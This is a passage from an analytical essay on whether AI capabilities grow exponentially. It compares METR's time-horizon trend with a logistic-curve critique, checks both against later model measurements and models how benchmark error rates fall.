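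The tasks are a more serious limitation. They come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with results that a computer can check. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. The human times also reflect people new to the project, such as a contractor in the first week. Someone who already knew the code would be faster.

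The formula for the time horizon has no upper limit, but the task set limits how long a horizon METR can measure reliably. As a model starts to succeed on most of the longest tasks, too few failures remain to show where its success rate drops to half. For this reason, METR added a warning in May 2026, together with its result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The time horizon therefore also saturates, and continuing the series will require longer tasks that people will have to spend days completing. METR also warns against treating its list as a complete record of the best models. For example, by summer 2026 it had not published a horizon for GPT-5.5.

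### Has the turning point already passed?

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that METR's data do not support exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons, in minutes, of METR's 15 record-setting models. The curve's turning point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. A logistic curve's upper limit is twice its value at the turning point, so the fit implied that the horizon would soon level off.

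Ge and colleagues' curve fits well, typically missing by about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. But they chose their curve to minimise misses in minutes, while METR minimised misses in the logarithm of minutes, so the comparison favours their curve, as they acknowledge. The choice matters for the same reason as in the ImageNet fits. A miss of 5 minutes is small for GPT-5, which has a horizon of 137 minutes on the original tasks, but larger than GPT-4's horizon of about 3.5 minutes. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the few newest models.

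Ge and colleagues also gave a reason to expect a plateau. They suggest that a model's horizon is its basic ability multiplied by the boost it gets from learning to reason, and that each follows its own S-curve. Growth in basic ability slowed in late 2024, but reasoning models arrived in time to keep the horizon growing. They proved that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last one flattens. If this is right, METR's trend can continue only as long as researchers keep finding advances as large as reasoning. This is a reasonable account of the past, but it doesn't predict how often such advances will come.

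They considered both a plateau and continued exponential growth plausible, and said they were not making a rigorous forecast. The paper later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML under a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

METR replies to such proposals that the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different upper limits. The algebra supports this, because a logistic curve with limit K lies below the matching exponential by the fraction h/K, where h is the current horizon. If the limit is 20 times the current horizon, the two curves differ by only 5%, far less than the uncertainty in any one horizon. METR's data therefore can't exclude a distant limit, though later measurements would exclude a near one if the horizon rose above it.

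Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* makes the more general complaint that people respond to any rising chart by saying that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, which is true but doesn't tell us when growth will slow. The complaint applies less to Ge and colleagues, who gave a date that later measurements could test.

Their paper doesn't state the curve's upper limit, but we can work out a maximum for it. The curve was still rising when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so it was higher then than at its turning point. Even if all of the curve's squared error came from GPT-5, the curve was at most about 20 minutes above that model's 137 minutes. Its value at the turning point was therefore below 157 minutes, and its limit, which is twice that value, is below 314 minutes, or 5.2 hours.

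The later readings come from METR's new tasks, which gave longer horizons. GPT-5's rose from 137 to 214 minutes, and raising the limit by the same proportion gives 8.2 hours. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours and Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The Mythos Preview figure is at the edge of what METR can measure, but the Opus 4.6 figure is below METR's 16-hour warning and about 1.5 times the most generous limit. The simple logistic curve therefore failed within weeks of publication. An early sign came in December 2025, when METR added Claude Opus 4.5 with a horizon 1.5 times GPT-5's, but the data that Ge and colleagues used stop at a slightly older model.

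METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, was also too low. Extended from GPT-5's time horizon of 214 minutes, it gives 6.4 hours for February 2026, about half the measured value. Doubling every 131 days gives 9.3 hours, and doubling every 89 days gives 14.7 hours.

The two-part model's projections stay close to METR's original trend until about July 2026, so the model has not failed. It puts the turning point for reasoning in June 2026 and predicts a plateau after that. METR can't test this with its current tasks, because a plateau above 16 hours would look much the same as continued growth. The ECI's record has kept rising since June, which is evidence against a general plateau. Epoch's comparison of eight curves included none that level off, so it could not have favoured a plateau.

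### Constant decline on a single test

If ability on a joined scale rises by v points a year, the error on a test with slope α falls at a fractional rate of αv times the accuracy. Near the top of the test, where accuracy is close to 100%, the yearly fall is therefore

1 − exp(−αv).

This is Liberman's rule, with a different percentage for each test, and it explains why the percentage could depend on the task. But all the tests share v, so a change in v changes every test's percentage. The next table uses the ECI's rates for models without reasoning and for the records since September 2024.

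| Test | Slope | Yearly fall in error at 6 points a year | At 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 38% | 67% |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 72% | 95% |

Under this model, a rate estimated from tests in 2023 would have been badly wrong by 2025. But WeirdML is also the test on which Epoch found no acceleration. A speed-up in the index is therefore only a reason to check each test's own record for a change of rate. Ho and colleagues' model explains about 71% of the variation in scores on the average benchmark with more than 25 results, so progress on an individual test can differ considerably from the index.

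We also can't use joined scales to confirm that the fall becomes constant, because that follows from using a logistic curve. If we replace the logistic curve in the example at the start of this section with the S-curve of the normal distribution, stretched to match it in the middle, Test A's scores in the first three years barely change.

| Year | Error on test A, logistic | Fall | Error on test A, normal | Fall |
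|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | – | 88% | – |
| 1 | 50% | 43% | 50% | 43% |
| 2 | 12% | 76% | 12% | 76% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 85% | 0.9% | 92% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 86% | 0.02% | 98% |

The yearly fall in the error rate settles at 86% with the logistic curve but keeps growing with the normal curve. The two curves differ clearly only when the error rate is below about 2%, and on most benchmarks faulty items would hide an error rate that small. Only a long series of results on one test with very few faulty items could show which curve is right.
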